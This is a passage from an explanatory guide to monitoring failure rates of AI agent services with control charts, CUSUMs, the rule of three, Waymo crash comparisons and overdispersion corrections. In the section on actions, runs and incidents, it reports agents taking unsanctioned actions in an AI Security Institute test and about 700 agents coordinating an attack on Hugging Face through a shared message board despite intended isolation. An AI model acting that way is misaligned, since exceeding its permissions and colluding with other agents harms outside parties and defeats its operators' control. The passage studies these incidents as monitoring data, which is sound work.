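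The operator should therefore calculate the limit from the exponential distribution. To match the false-alarm probability of one side of a normal three-sigma chart, it would set 1 − e^(−x) equal to 0.00135 for each gap, where x is the gap in millions of tasks. This gives a limit of about 1,350 tasks. The chart signals only if a severe failure comes within about 1,350 tasks of the previous one, which the service completes in roughly 68 minutes.

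This limit is nearly useless. If the failure rate rises tenfold, to 10 per million tasks, the average gap between failures is still 100,000 tasks, and only 1.3 percent of gaps are shorter than 1,350. The chart would therefore take an average of about 75 severe failures to signal, which is about 37 weeks at two failures a week.

The probability of 0.00135 is part of the problem. It suits a chart that gains a point every hour or every day, but severe failures at the baseline rate add a point only every five weeks, so the average time between false alarms is about 71 years. An operator that accepted a false alarm every 57 weeks, as on the weekly chart, could act on any gap shorter than about 92,000 tasks and would detect a doubled rate in 15 weeks, compared with 16 for the weekly chart. Measuring gaps avoids the arbitrary boundary between weeks, but a single gap is very weak evidence.

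Gap charts are better at showing improvement, because a gap can be as long as the service's record allows. An unchanged service goes 6.6 million tasks, or 33 weeks, without a severe failure only 0.135 percent of the time, so an operator who saw a gap that long could reasonably conclude that the rate had fallen. However, such a gap would take five years to appear on average if the rate had halved, and about 47 weeks if it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

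The exponential distribution assumes that the chance of a failure doesn't depend on how long the service has run since the last failure. *A Semi-Empirical Bayesian Chart to Monitor Weibull Percentiles* (Erto, Pallotta and Mastrangelo, 2013) uses the more flexible Weibull distribution, which is the same as the exponential when its shape parameter is 1. The paper associates values below 1 with early failures, for example in new technology, and values above 1 with wear. If the severe failures had a shape of 0.8 and the same average gap, about 0.56 percent of gaps would be shorter than 1,350 tasks, four times the planned share.

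### Adding several gaps together

One short gap between failures can easily happen by chance, but five in a row are much less likely to, so an operator can wait for several failures and add up the gaps. The sum of r exponential gaps follows a gamma distribution. Erto and colleagues name the exponential and gamma distributions as the usual basis for monitoring the time between failures.

The r-th failure comes within x million tasks exactly when those tasks contain at least r failures, so the probability of a short sum is the probability that a Poisson count with mean λx is at least r. The next table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in the failure rate, with the false-alarm probability held at 0.00135 for each plotted point.

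| Gaps added for each point | The chart signals if their sum is below | Average number of failures before a signal | Average number of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 tasks | 75 | 37 |
| 2 | 53,000 tasks | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 212,000 tasks | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 792,000 tasks | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Adding gaps helps because their random variation partly cancels out. The standard deviation of one gap equals its mean, but for a sum of five gaps it is only 45 percent of the mean. At ten times the normal failure rate, five gaps add up to 500,000 tasks on average, well below the limit of 792,000. A single gap averages 100,000 tasks, far above its limit of 1,350.

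An operator that adds five gaps gets a point only every 25 weeks at the baseline rate, so it can use a much looser limit without frequent false alarms. If each point had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the operator would act when five severe failures occurred within 1.97 million tasks. It would get a false alarm about every 500 weeks and detect a doubled failure rate after 35 weeks on average.

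The disadvantage is that the operator must wait for the fifth failure in each group. If the failure rate rises halfway through a group, the group also includes normal gaps from before the rise, which makes the change harder to detect. If severe failures are very harmful, waiting for five of them may be unacceptable. The operator might then investigate every severe failure individually and use the chart only to judge whether the rate has changed.

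### The Poisson CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, also combines evidence from several failures, but without fixed groups. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For counts, the operator calculates a score each week from the previous score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

The score starts at S₀ = 0. Each week t, the number of failures Xₜ is added to the score and a reference value k is subtracted, but the score never falls below zero. The chart signals when the score reaches a threshold h. At the normal failure rate, the average weekly count is below k, so the score keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises enough that the average count exceeds k, the score tends to climb.

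The best k depends on the rise that the operator most wants to detect. Call the normal mean μ₀ and the higher mean μ₁. For a week with x failures, the Poisson probability under μ₁ divided by the probability under μ₀ is

(μ₁/μ₀)ˣ × e^(−(μ₁ − μ₀))

The logarithm of this ratio measures how strongly the week's count favours the higher rate. It equals x ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀). Dividing by ln(μ₁/μ₀) gives x − k, where

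k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀)

For detecting a doubling from 0.2 to 0.4 severe failures a week, the formula gives k = 0.2/0.693 = 0.29. An operator concerned mainly with a tenfold rise would use k = 0.78, which makes the score less sensitive to small changes.

Rounding 0.29 up to one third makes the chart easy to keep by hand. If the operator multiplies every score by 3, each severe failure adds three points and each week subtracts one. With h = 4, the operator acts when the tally reaches 12. The following series is an invented example.

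| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tally | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The failure in week 2 has no lasting effect, because two quiet weeks bring the tally back to zero. From week 5, failures come too quickly for that, and the chart signals in week 13. No week has more than one severe failure, so the weekly c chart never signals. The tally was last at zero in week 4, which suggests the operator should look for a cause around week 5.

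The next table compares the methods, with every figure an average number of weeks before a signal.

| The operator acts after | Rate unchanged (false alarm) | Rate doubled | Rate ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more severe failures in a week | 57 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 3 or more severe failures in a week | 871 | 126 | 3.1 |
| One gap shorter than 1,350 tasks | 3,700 | 930 | 37 |
| Five gaps adding up to less than 1.97 million tasks | 500 | 35 | 2.5 |
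| A CUSUM tally of 12 | 517 | 36 | 3.0 |

The CUSUM and the five-gap chart perform almost identically, and both are much better than the weekly count. The figures assume that the rise begins when the CUSUM is at zero and the five-gap chart is starting a new group. The CUSUM can still track a rise that begins at another time, so it is probably the better default. But even the best of these charts needs about eight months to detect a doubling of the failure rate with a tolerable number of false alarms. In that time the service would have about 14 severe failures instead of the usual 7.

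The weighted-average chart that Weiß simulated also has a memory. It gives the latest count a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. When the mean was 2 failures per period and false alarms came about 370 periods apart, the chart took 106 periods on average to detect a rise in the mean to 2.25. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) develops a CUSUM for failure rates that runs in continuous time, so the operator needn't wait for the end of a week. The paper gives an upper bound on the average delay in detecting a rise, and suggests using simulation to estimate the time between false alarms.

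### A record without failures

A new or unusually safe service may have no severe failures to chart. Its observed rate is then zero, but its true rate could be well above that. Statisticians use the rule of three to calculate how high the true rate could reasonably be.

If each of n tasks fails with probability p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The operator looks for the highest p that would still give a clean record at least 5 percent of the time:

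e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

After n clean tasks, meaning tasks with no severe failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the severe failure rate is about 3/n. After one week and 200,000 clean tasks, the agent service's operators could claim only that its rate was below 15 per million. Claiming a rate below 2 per million would take 1.5 million clean tasks, or seven and a half weeks.

A service with a true rate of 1 per million, half the maximum that the claim allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 1.5 million tasks without a severe failure. An operator that insists on a perfect record will therefore usually reject such a service. Allowing some failures requires more tasks. With one failure, the upper bound is 4.7/n, so the same claim would take 2.4 million tasks.

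The rule also explains why rare failures are hard to forecast before release. A developer that runs 3,000 test tasks without a severe failure can claim only that the rate is below one in a thousand, and that limit is a thousand times the agent service's baseline rate.

### An exact interval for five failures

The operator can calculate an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of severe failures with the method used earlier for the 100 ordinary failures. A Poisson count with a mean of 1.62 has a 0.025 probability of being 5 or more, and one with a mean of 11.67 has the same probability of being 5 or less. Dividing both means by 5 million tasks gives an interval of 0.32 to 2.33 severe failures per million tasks.

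The normal approximation instead gives 5 ± 1.96√5, which is 0.6 to 9.4 failures, or 0.12 to 1.88 per million. An operator using this interval would wrongly rule out a rate of 2 per million. The approximation makes the interval symmetric, although five failures are easier to reconcile with a much higher rate than with a rate near zero. With no failures, the approximation is useless because it gives an interval from zero to zero.

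The exact interval is wide, with an upper end seven times its lower end. A Bayesian could narrow it only by using information from outside the record. The width also makes the chart for severe failures less reliable, because the operator calculated its limits from the same five events. The weekly chart that signals at 2 would have a false alarm every nine and a half years at the lower end of the interval and every twelve weeks at the upper end.

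Gap charts have the same problem. In simulations for *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025), charts designed for an average run length of about 370 had average run lengths that varied widely with the baseline. The standard deviation was 136 with 30 baseline events and still 45 with 500. The agent service would take nearly 50 years to have 500 severe failures.

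### How much driving rare harms demand

Driverless cars are the best-documented example of this problem in AI, because fatal crashes are rare and operators can measure exposure in miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report of 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

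3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a fleet would need about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

These figures are calculations of what a demonstration would require, not measurements of any driverless car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance in the calculation. That doesn't complete the demonstration. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, but would have none 5 percent of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically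 significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately.

### What the Waymo comparisons can establish

The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes because there are more of them. An early comparison by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80 percent lower rate of crashes with a reported injury, according to a review in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The same researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. With the larger record, they could divide crashes into eleven types, and they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

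Waymo applies the methods from these papers to its newer data. The next table uses its figures through June 2026. Waymo publishes rounded rates and differences, so the counts are approximate. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method and treat the human benchmark as known.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
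| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |

The benchmark predicts 58 serious crashes, so a record of three is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference. Even the cautious end of the interval is an 85 percent reduction. The size of the benchmark has little effect on these intervals because nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller record. In Waymo's example, which uses an earlier record of 34 airbag crashes, the interval hardly changed once the human drivers' record exceeded 100 million miles.

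Dividing the data by city or crash type makes the counts small again. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet only as safe as Atlanta's human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of driving that far without a serious crash. Waymo also had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with the benchmark's 13, but a fleet whose true rate matched the benchmark would have 9 or fewer about one time in six.

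The intervals also don't account for errors in the human benchmark. Driverless operators must report even minor collisions, but many human drivers never report theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

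The place and time of driving also matter. Waymo (2026) says that the share of its fleet's miles driven overnight is four times that of the average human driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, combined crash records with traffic data to adjust for this over 127 million miles. They calculated that human drivers with the same mix of places and times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Against this benchmark, Waymo's rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 90 percent lower, with an interval of 78 to 100 percent. The reduction in these crashes was statistically significant at only some times of day, while the reduction in milder crashes was significant at all of them.

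Waymo employees wrote most of this research, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the incident reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that only 22 percent of 736 crashes across several companies met this standard, and that 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

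The 64 crashes over about 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06. The Poisson interval for that reduction is about 60 to 76 percent, which doesn't allow for mistakes in judging the reports. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but the institute warned that the sample there was small.

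Jacobs points out two limits of the comparison in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the result may not hold against an attentive driver. Waymo's cars also tended to use slower streets, and half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower driving generally makes crashes less severe, so some of the difference may come from the choice of roads.

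The results apply only to Waymo. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it cover every company that reports driverless crashes. This comparison shows which types are unusually common among a company's crashes, but it can't show whether the company crashes more or less often than human drivers.

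The best evidence on deaths is still indirect. The large reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate plausible, but the category combines deaths with serious injuries, and three events are too few to show how the two differ. Waymo says its cars are designed to avoid common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. It also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal fatal errors that only a driverless car would make.

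Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo is setting out local baselines for fatal crashes before making any comparison. This is good practice because, with only a few deaths in the record, the choice of benchmark could easily decide the result.

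## Why do failure rates vary more than chance predicts?

Binomial and Poisson limits assume that failures are independent and that the failure rate is constant. If either assumption is wrong, failure counts usually vary more from week to week than the formulas predict, which statisticians call overdispersion. The limits are then too narrow, and the operator gets many more false alarms than planned.

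### How clusters add variation

Suppose the agent service still averages 4 ordinary failures a week, but only 2 of them happen singly. The other 2 come from clusters of five, for example because a customer submits the same request five times and it fails every time. There are 0.4 such clusters a week on average. If single failures and clusters both arrive at random, each group adds its weekly number times the square of its size to the variance of the weekly count:

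2 × 1² + 0.4 × 5² = 12

If weekly failures followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, their variance would also be 4, and an operator that acts at 11 failures would have a false alarm about every 352 weeks. With the same mean but the larger variance in this example, the operator would have one about every 17 weeks.

Even a very weak link between tasks can have this effect. If every pair of a week's n tasks has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the count is

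np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 200,000 tasks, a correlation of 0.00001 is enough to triple the variance. Nobody would notice so small a correlation by comparing individual tasks.

A fluctuating rate also adds variation. If the weekly mean varies around 4 with variance v, the variance of the count is 4 + v. This formula applies when the rate fluctuates around a stable level. After a lasting change, the old baseline no longer describes the service.

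### Why copies of one model fail together

A service's agents are usually copies of one model with the same instructions, so a request that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the others to fail too. A faulty release also reaches all of them at once.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how strongly such failures overlap. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and checked whether pairs of programs failed the same tests. If failures are independent, a program that fails F₁ of T tests and another that fails F₂ share F₁F₂/T failures on average. Two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests would then share 0.9 failures on average, and only one such pair in 120 would share all three. About 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence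 predicts on ordinary inputs, and 72 percent did on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

The researchers also let groups of five programs vote on each answer. When one model had written all five, voting improved reliability by only 24 percent as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. When at least two models had contributed, the figure was 44 percent. Varying the prompting style had almost no effect, so an operator probably can't make its agents fail independently by rewording their instructions.

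Some of the overlap must come from differences in difficulty, because many programs fail a hard test whether or not they share a fault. This matters little to an operator, since hard requests can also arrive together. The effect may differ in size for current agents, because several of the models were small or old and the researchers left out problems that were too easy or too difficult.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

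The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the shared weakness, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models agree on an answer that is marked wrong. Still, an operator that divides tasks between two companies' models, or uses one model to check another's work, shouldn't assume that the models fail independently. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

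### Why large numbers make the limits too narrow

The agent service's 200,000 tasks produce about 1 million outputs a week, such as messages and files. Suppose an automatic checker finds minor failures, such as formatting errors, in 2 percent of them. The binomial standard deviation of the weekly rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000,000) = 0.00014

Chance alone gives the weekly failure rate a standard deviation of 0.014 percentage points, so the three-sigma limits around a rate of 2 percent run from 1.96 to 2.04 percent. But the underlying rate also moves a little for harmless reasons, such as a holiday or a different mix of requests. If this movement has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, about two weeks in three will fall outside the limits.

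A larger sample reduces the variation due to chance but not the changes in the underlying rate. Here the rate varies by 5 percent of its average. If the rate of ordinary failures varied by the same proportion, the variance of their weekly count would rise only from 4 to 4.04, which the operator could ignore. Chance and the changing rate contribute equally to the variance when the count averages 400 a week. A slightly unsteady rate is therefore mainly a problem for frequent failures, while clusters of failures can also make the limits unreliable for rare ones.

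*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a severe example of this problem. It reproduces 20 weeks of records from emergency departments in England's National Health Service (NHS), which had about 280,000 attendances a week. On average, departments failed to see 4.7 percent of patients within four hours. A p chart of this percentage has limits of about 4.6 and 4.8 percent, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, so the chart doesn't help identify the unusual weeks.

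### Testing for overdispersion

A dispersion test compares the variation in the baseline with the variation that the formula predicts. The operator first converts each week's result into a standardised value:

z = (observed rate − average rate) / predicted standard deviation

It then squares these values, adds them up and divides the total by the number of weeks minus one. If failures are independent and the rate is constant, the result should be close to 1. With 25 weeks of data, chance alone gives a ratio above 1.52 only 5 percent of the time. The service with clusters of five has a true ratio of 3, and the emergency departments' records give 116. *Ready for Prime Time*, from the statistical software vendor Minitab, describes an automated version that compares the ratio of observed to expected variation with a 95 percent upper limit.

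Mild overdispersion is easy to miss in a short baseline. If the true ratio is 1.5, a test on 25 weeks of data will detect it only about half the time.

A quicker check is to plot the data on an individuals chart, which Wheeler recommended for counts. If its limits are much wider than those of the p chart or u chart, the data are probably overdispersed.

### Laney's p′ and u′ charts

In the 1950s, engineers at Western Electric already knew about overdispersion and recommended the individuals chart for it, according to Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*. That chart has the same limits every week, although a quiet week should have wider limits than a busy one. In 2002 David Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, published a chart that measures the extra variation but still adjusts the limits for exposure. The operator calculates it in four steps:

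1. Convert each week's rate into a standardised value z, as in the dispersion test.
2. Calculate the absolute difference between each z and the one before it.
3. Divide the average of these differences by 1.128 to get a correction factor, σ_z. (For independent, normally distributed values, the average difference is 1.128 standard deviations.)
4. Multiply the width of the ordinary limits by σ_z.

If σ_p is the binomial standard deviation for the week, the limits of the p′ chart are

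p ± 3 × σ_p × σ_z

The u′ chart applies the same correction to failures per unit of exposure. For the emergency departments, the average difference is 12.0, so σ_z is 10.6. The limits widen to about 3.4 and 6.0 percent, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. For the agent service's minor failures, σ_z would be about 7.2, which gives limits of 1.7 and 2.3 percent.

Without overdispersion, σ_z is close to 1 and the chart barely differs from an ordinary one, so Laney recommends his charts as a default. But σ_z is an estimate, and with 25 weeks of data it is typically off by nearly a fifth. An error of that size would put the upper limit for the minor failures at about 2.25 or 2.35 percent instead of 2.3.

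### Multiplicative and additive adjustments

Laney's correction is multiplicative, meaning that it widens the limits by the same factor whatever the week's exposure. An additive adjustment instead treats the movement of the underlying rate as a separate source of variation, with its own standard deviation τ. The two standard deviations are

multiplicative: σ_p × √φ

additive: √(σ_p² + τ²)

Here φ is the ratio from the dispersion test, and Laney's σ_z corresponds to √φ. The statistician David Spiegelhalter described both adjustments for comparing hospitals and preferred the additive one because it assumes that hospitals' true rates differ for reasons nobody has measured. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter and Grigg (2011) proposed that continuous monitoring also use standardised values adjusted for overdispersion.

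At 1 million outputs a week, the two adjustments give the same limits for minor failures. They differ when the volume changes.

| Outputs in the week | Ordinary p chart | Multiplicative adjustment | Additive adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.87 to 2.13 percent | 1.04 to 2.96 percent | 1.67 to 2.33 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 1.96 to 2.04 percent | 1.70 to 2.30 percent | 1.70 to 2.30 percent |
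| 4,000,000 | 1.98 to 2.02 percent | 1.85 to 2.15 percent | 1.70 to 2.30 percent |

Whether additive or multiplicative limits are correct depends on the source of the extra variation. If a changing mix of requests moves the rate for the whole service, the additive limits are correct, because more outputs won't average the movement away. The multiplicative limits would then give a false alarm about every eight weeks at 4 million outputs and miss large changes at 100,000. If the extra variation comes from clusters that stay the same size as the service grows, the multiplicative limits are correct, because more outputs average the variation away.

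According to Significance, a statistics magazine, additive limits for hospital deaths stop narrowing as expected deaths increase, and the NHS uses such limits to monitor its hospital trusts. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (2021) presents a newer method for when both the normal rate and the sample size vary, and reports that the method avoids some problems with the usual charts.

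Extreme weeks in the baseline can loosen either set of limits, just as they can loosen ICAO's alert lines. Spiegelhalter's remedy is to replace the most extreme standardised values with less extreme ones before estimating φ or τ.

### Negative-binomial limits for small counts

The adjustments above produce symmetric limits, which suit large counts. For small counts, an operator can replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which results when the Poisson mean itself varies from week to week according to a gamma distribution. Its variance is

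μ + μ²/k

A smaller k means more overdispersion. For the service with clusters, the mean is 4 and the variance is 12, so 16/k = 8 and k = 2. The probability of exactly x failures in a week is then

P(x) = (x + 1) × (1/3)² × (2/3)ˣ

With a variance of 12, the three-sigma limit is 4 + 3√12 = 14.4, so the operator would act at 15 failures. Under the negative binomial, 1.4 percent of weeks have 15 or more, which means a false alarm about every 73 weeks. To limit false alarms to one every 350 weeks, the operator would have to act at 20.

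The exact threshold depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. If every cluster contains five failures, an operator that acts at 18 failures will have a false alarm about every 318 weeks. The operator will take 22 weeks on average to notice that single failures and clusters have both doubled in frequency, compared with 5.4 weeks for a doubled rate of independent failures.

### What wider limits can hide

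The main objection to widening the limits is that a fault can then be accepted as background variation. Suppose the minor-failure rate is 1.95 percent in four weeks out of five, but a badly tested release raises it to 2.20 percent in the fifth. The average is 2 percent and the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, as in the earlier example. Every bad week falls inside the widened limits of 1.7 and 2.3 percent, so the chart never signals. Each bad week adds 2,500 failures, for a total of about 26,000 a year, which the operator could prevent by testing its releases properly.

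Wider limits can also hide improvements. SigmaZone, a software vendor, shows a p chart that flagged four batches for having unusually few defects. After Laney's correction, the lower limit fell below zero, so the chart could no longer flag a low rate. SigmaZone suggests calculating separate limits for the periods before and after a known change if that change caused the variation.

These are good reasons to look for causes before widening the limits. The operator can start by comparing the bad weeks with its release dates and by separating different kinds of work. Suppose 4 percent of code outputs and 1 percent of text outputs have minor failures, and code makes up a third of the total, so the overall rate is 2 percent. If the share of code varies with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, this alone gives the overall rate a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Charting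 code and text separately would remove this variation without widening the limits.

The next step is to group failures that have the same cause and count each group as one episode. The service with clusters averages 2 single failures and 0.4 clusters a week, or 2.4 episodes. Episodes are independent in this example, so an ordinary c chart works. Its upper limit is 2.4 + 3√2.4 = 7.05, so the operator acts at 8 episodes. The chart gives a false alarm about every 300 weeks and detects a doubling in 8.8 weeks, compared with 22 for the chart of individual failures. The operator should widen the limits only for variation that remains after these steps.

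A chart that counts episodes doesn't show how large they are. If the typical cluster grows from five failures to ten, the service will have 6 failures a week instead of 4, but still 2.4 episodes. The operator should therefore also record the number of failures in each episode. The operator also needs the total number of failures to compare the failure rate with its ceiling, because one fault that deletes five customers' files causes five harms.

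### Actions, runs and incidents

A case from 2026 shows how strongly AI failures can cluster, and how much the result depends on whether one counts actions, runs or connected behaviours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents in 10 of the runs. The institute says these "were not separate incidents" but belonged to a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained effort by a single agent.

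*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how agents at OpenAI coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), 700 of 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

| Case | Unit counted | Result |
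|---|---|---|
| AISI test | Action | 19, or 16 per 100 runs |
| AISI test | Run | 10 of 122, or 8 percent |
| AISI test | Incident | 1 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agent | about 700 of 1,200, or 58 percent |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Incident | 1 |

A standard confidence interval for AISI's 10 runs out of 122 is about 4 to 15 percent, but it assumes that the runs were independent. These runs were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A number of runs also had the same misconfigured prompt. The rate also varied by model. Nine of the 10 came from the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one came from the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none came from the 44 runs with other models.

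The agents that attacked Hugging Face were even less independent. If each had decided separately whether to join, the 95 percent interval for their participation rate would be about 55 to 61 percent. But they communicated through a shared message board. They may also have had a common trigger, since TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes an outside security specialist who blames roughly 200 impossible test tasks. The 1,200 agents in this one incident therefore provide little more evidence about how often such attacks happen than a single observation would. Another group of the same size might have no participants, or every agent might join.

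An incident like this would ruin a baseline that counted individual failures. If one week of the agent service's 25-week baseline had 700 extra failures, the average would rise from 4 to 32 a week, and the upper limit on an individuals chart would be about 190. The failure rate could then rise fortyfold without triggering a signal. If the operator counted the incident as one episode, the average would barely change.

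The operator should write its grouping rule before monitoring begins and apply the same rule to the baseline. For example, the rule might count failures as one episode if they come from the same release and produce the same error within 24 hours. Without a fixed rule, a manager could merge a bad week's failures into one episode to keep the count below the limit.

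## What if the system, its users or the counting of failures changes?

The overdispersed services in the earlier examples had failure rates that fluctuated around a stable level. AI services also change permanently, and statisticians then call the failure rate non-stationary. The effect on the limit depends on the source of the change.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the failure rate | Effect on the old limit |
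|---|---|---|---|
| The system | A new model or tool | The rate changes for the same tasks | It can show that the new version is worse than the old one, but doesn't describe the new version's normal variation |
| Users and tasks | More difficult requests | The average rate changes, although the agents handle each kind of task as before | It is too low or too high for the new mix |
| Detection and reporting | A better checker or complaint form | Only the recorded rate changes | It applies to a count that the operator no longer makes |

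An operator that sees its weekly failure count double can't tell from the count alone whether the system, its users or the counting method has changed. The ceiling stays the same in every case. If customers bring harder tasks, the operator may have good reason to raise its control limit, but the harm per task has still increased.

### A new baseline for each version

After an update, the operator can collect a new baseline and calculate new limits, but the record will be short. Suppose the agent service gets a new version every eight weeks and the operator uses the first four as the baseline. At the usual rate, the operator would see 16 failures in that time, which gives a 95 percent interval for the failure rate of 2.3 to 6.5 a week. The new limit would be imprecise and would not be available until halfway through the eight weeks. Until then the operator needs a provisional limit, which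 a later section covers.

Setting a new baseline after each update also lets the failure rate creep up, because each baseline includes any increase from the last update. Suppose every version fails 10 percent more often than the one before. If the mean rises from 4 to 4.4 failures a week, a chart that signals at 11 would take 176 weeks on average to do so. After five updates the mean is 6.4 a week, above the operator's ceiling of 6, and the control limit has risen from 10 to 14.

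The operator can prevent this by also comparing each version with the original baseline. Over eight weeks, the fifth version would average 52 failures, compared with the 32 expected from the original baseline, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

A new version often arrives together with new users or a new checker, so a comparison with past weeks can mix up the effects of several changes. Running the old and new versions at the same time on randomly divided tasks avoids this, because both have the same users and the same checker. If the new version fails twice as often, ten weeks of dividing the tasks evenly would give about 20 failures for the old version and 40 for the new. If the failure rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the old version would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But half of the tasks go to the worse version for those ten weeks.

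### A changing mix of tasks

Suppose 90 percent of the agent service's tasks are simple and fail at a rate of 10 per million, while the other 10 percent are hard and fail at 110 per million. The overall rate is 20 per million, as before. Doubling the share of hard tasks would by itself raise the overall rate to 30 per million, the operator's ceiling.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide worse performance. If the share of hard tasks halves, the service should average only 3 failures a week. If the agents also began to fail a third more often on both kinds of task, the average would return to 4 and the chart would look normal.

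One remedy is stratification, or keeping a separate chart for each kind of task, as suggested earlier for code and text. The three-sigma limits are 5.8 failures a week for simple tasks and 6.6 for hard ones, so the operator acts at 6 and 7 failures respectively. These limits still need adjusting for exposure, as on a u chart.

Using two charts causes more false alarms. Together they give a false alarm about every 56 weeks and detect a doubling of both rates in 3.5 weeks. A single chart that signals at 10 detects the doubling just as fast and gives a false alarm only every 123 weeks. With ten equally large categories, three-sigma charts would give a false alarm about every 13 weeks.

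The operator can instead keep one chart and recalculate the expected count each week. To do this, it multiplies the number of tasks of each kind by that kind's baseline failure rate and adds the results. In a week with 20 percent hard tasks, it expects 6 failures and sets the limit at 6 + 3√6 = 13.3.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

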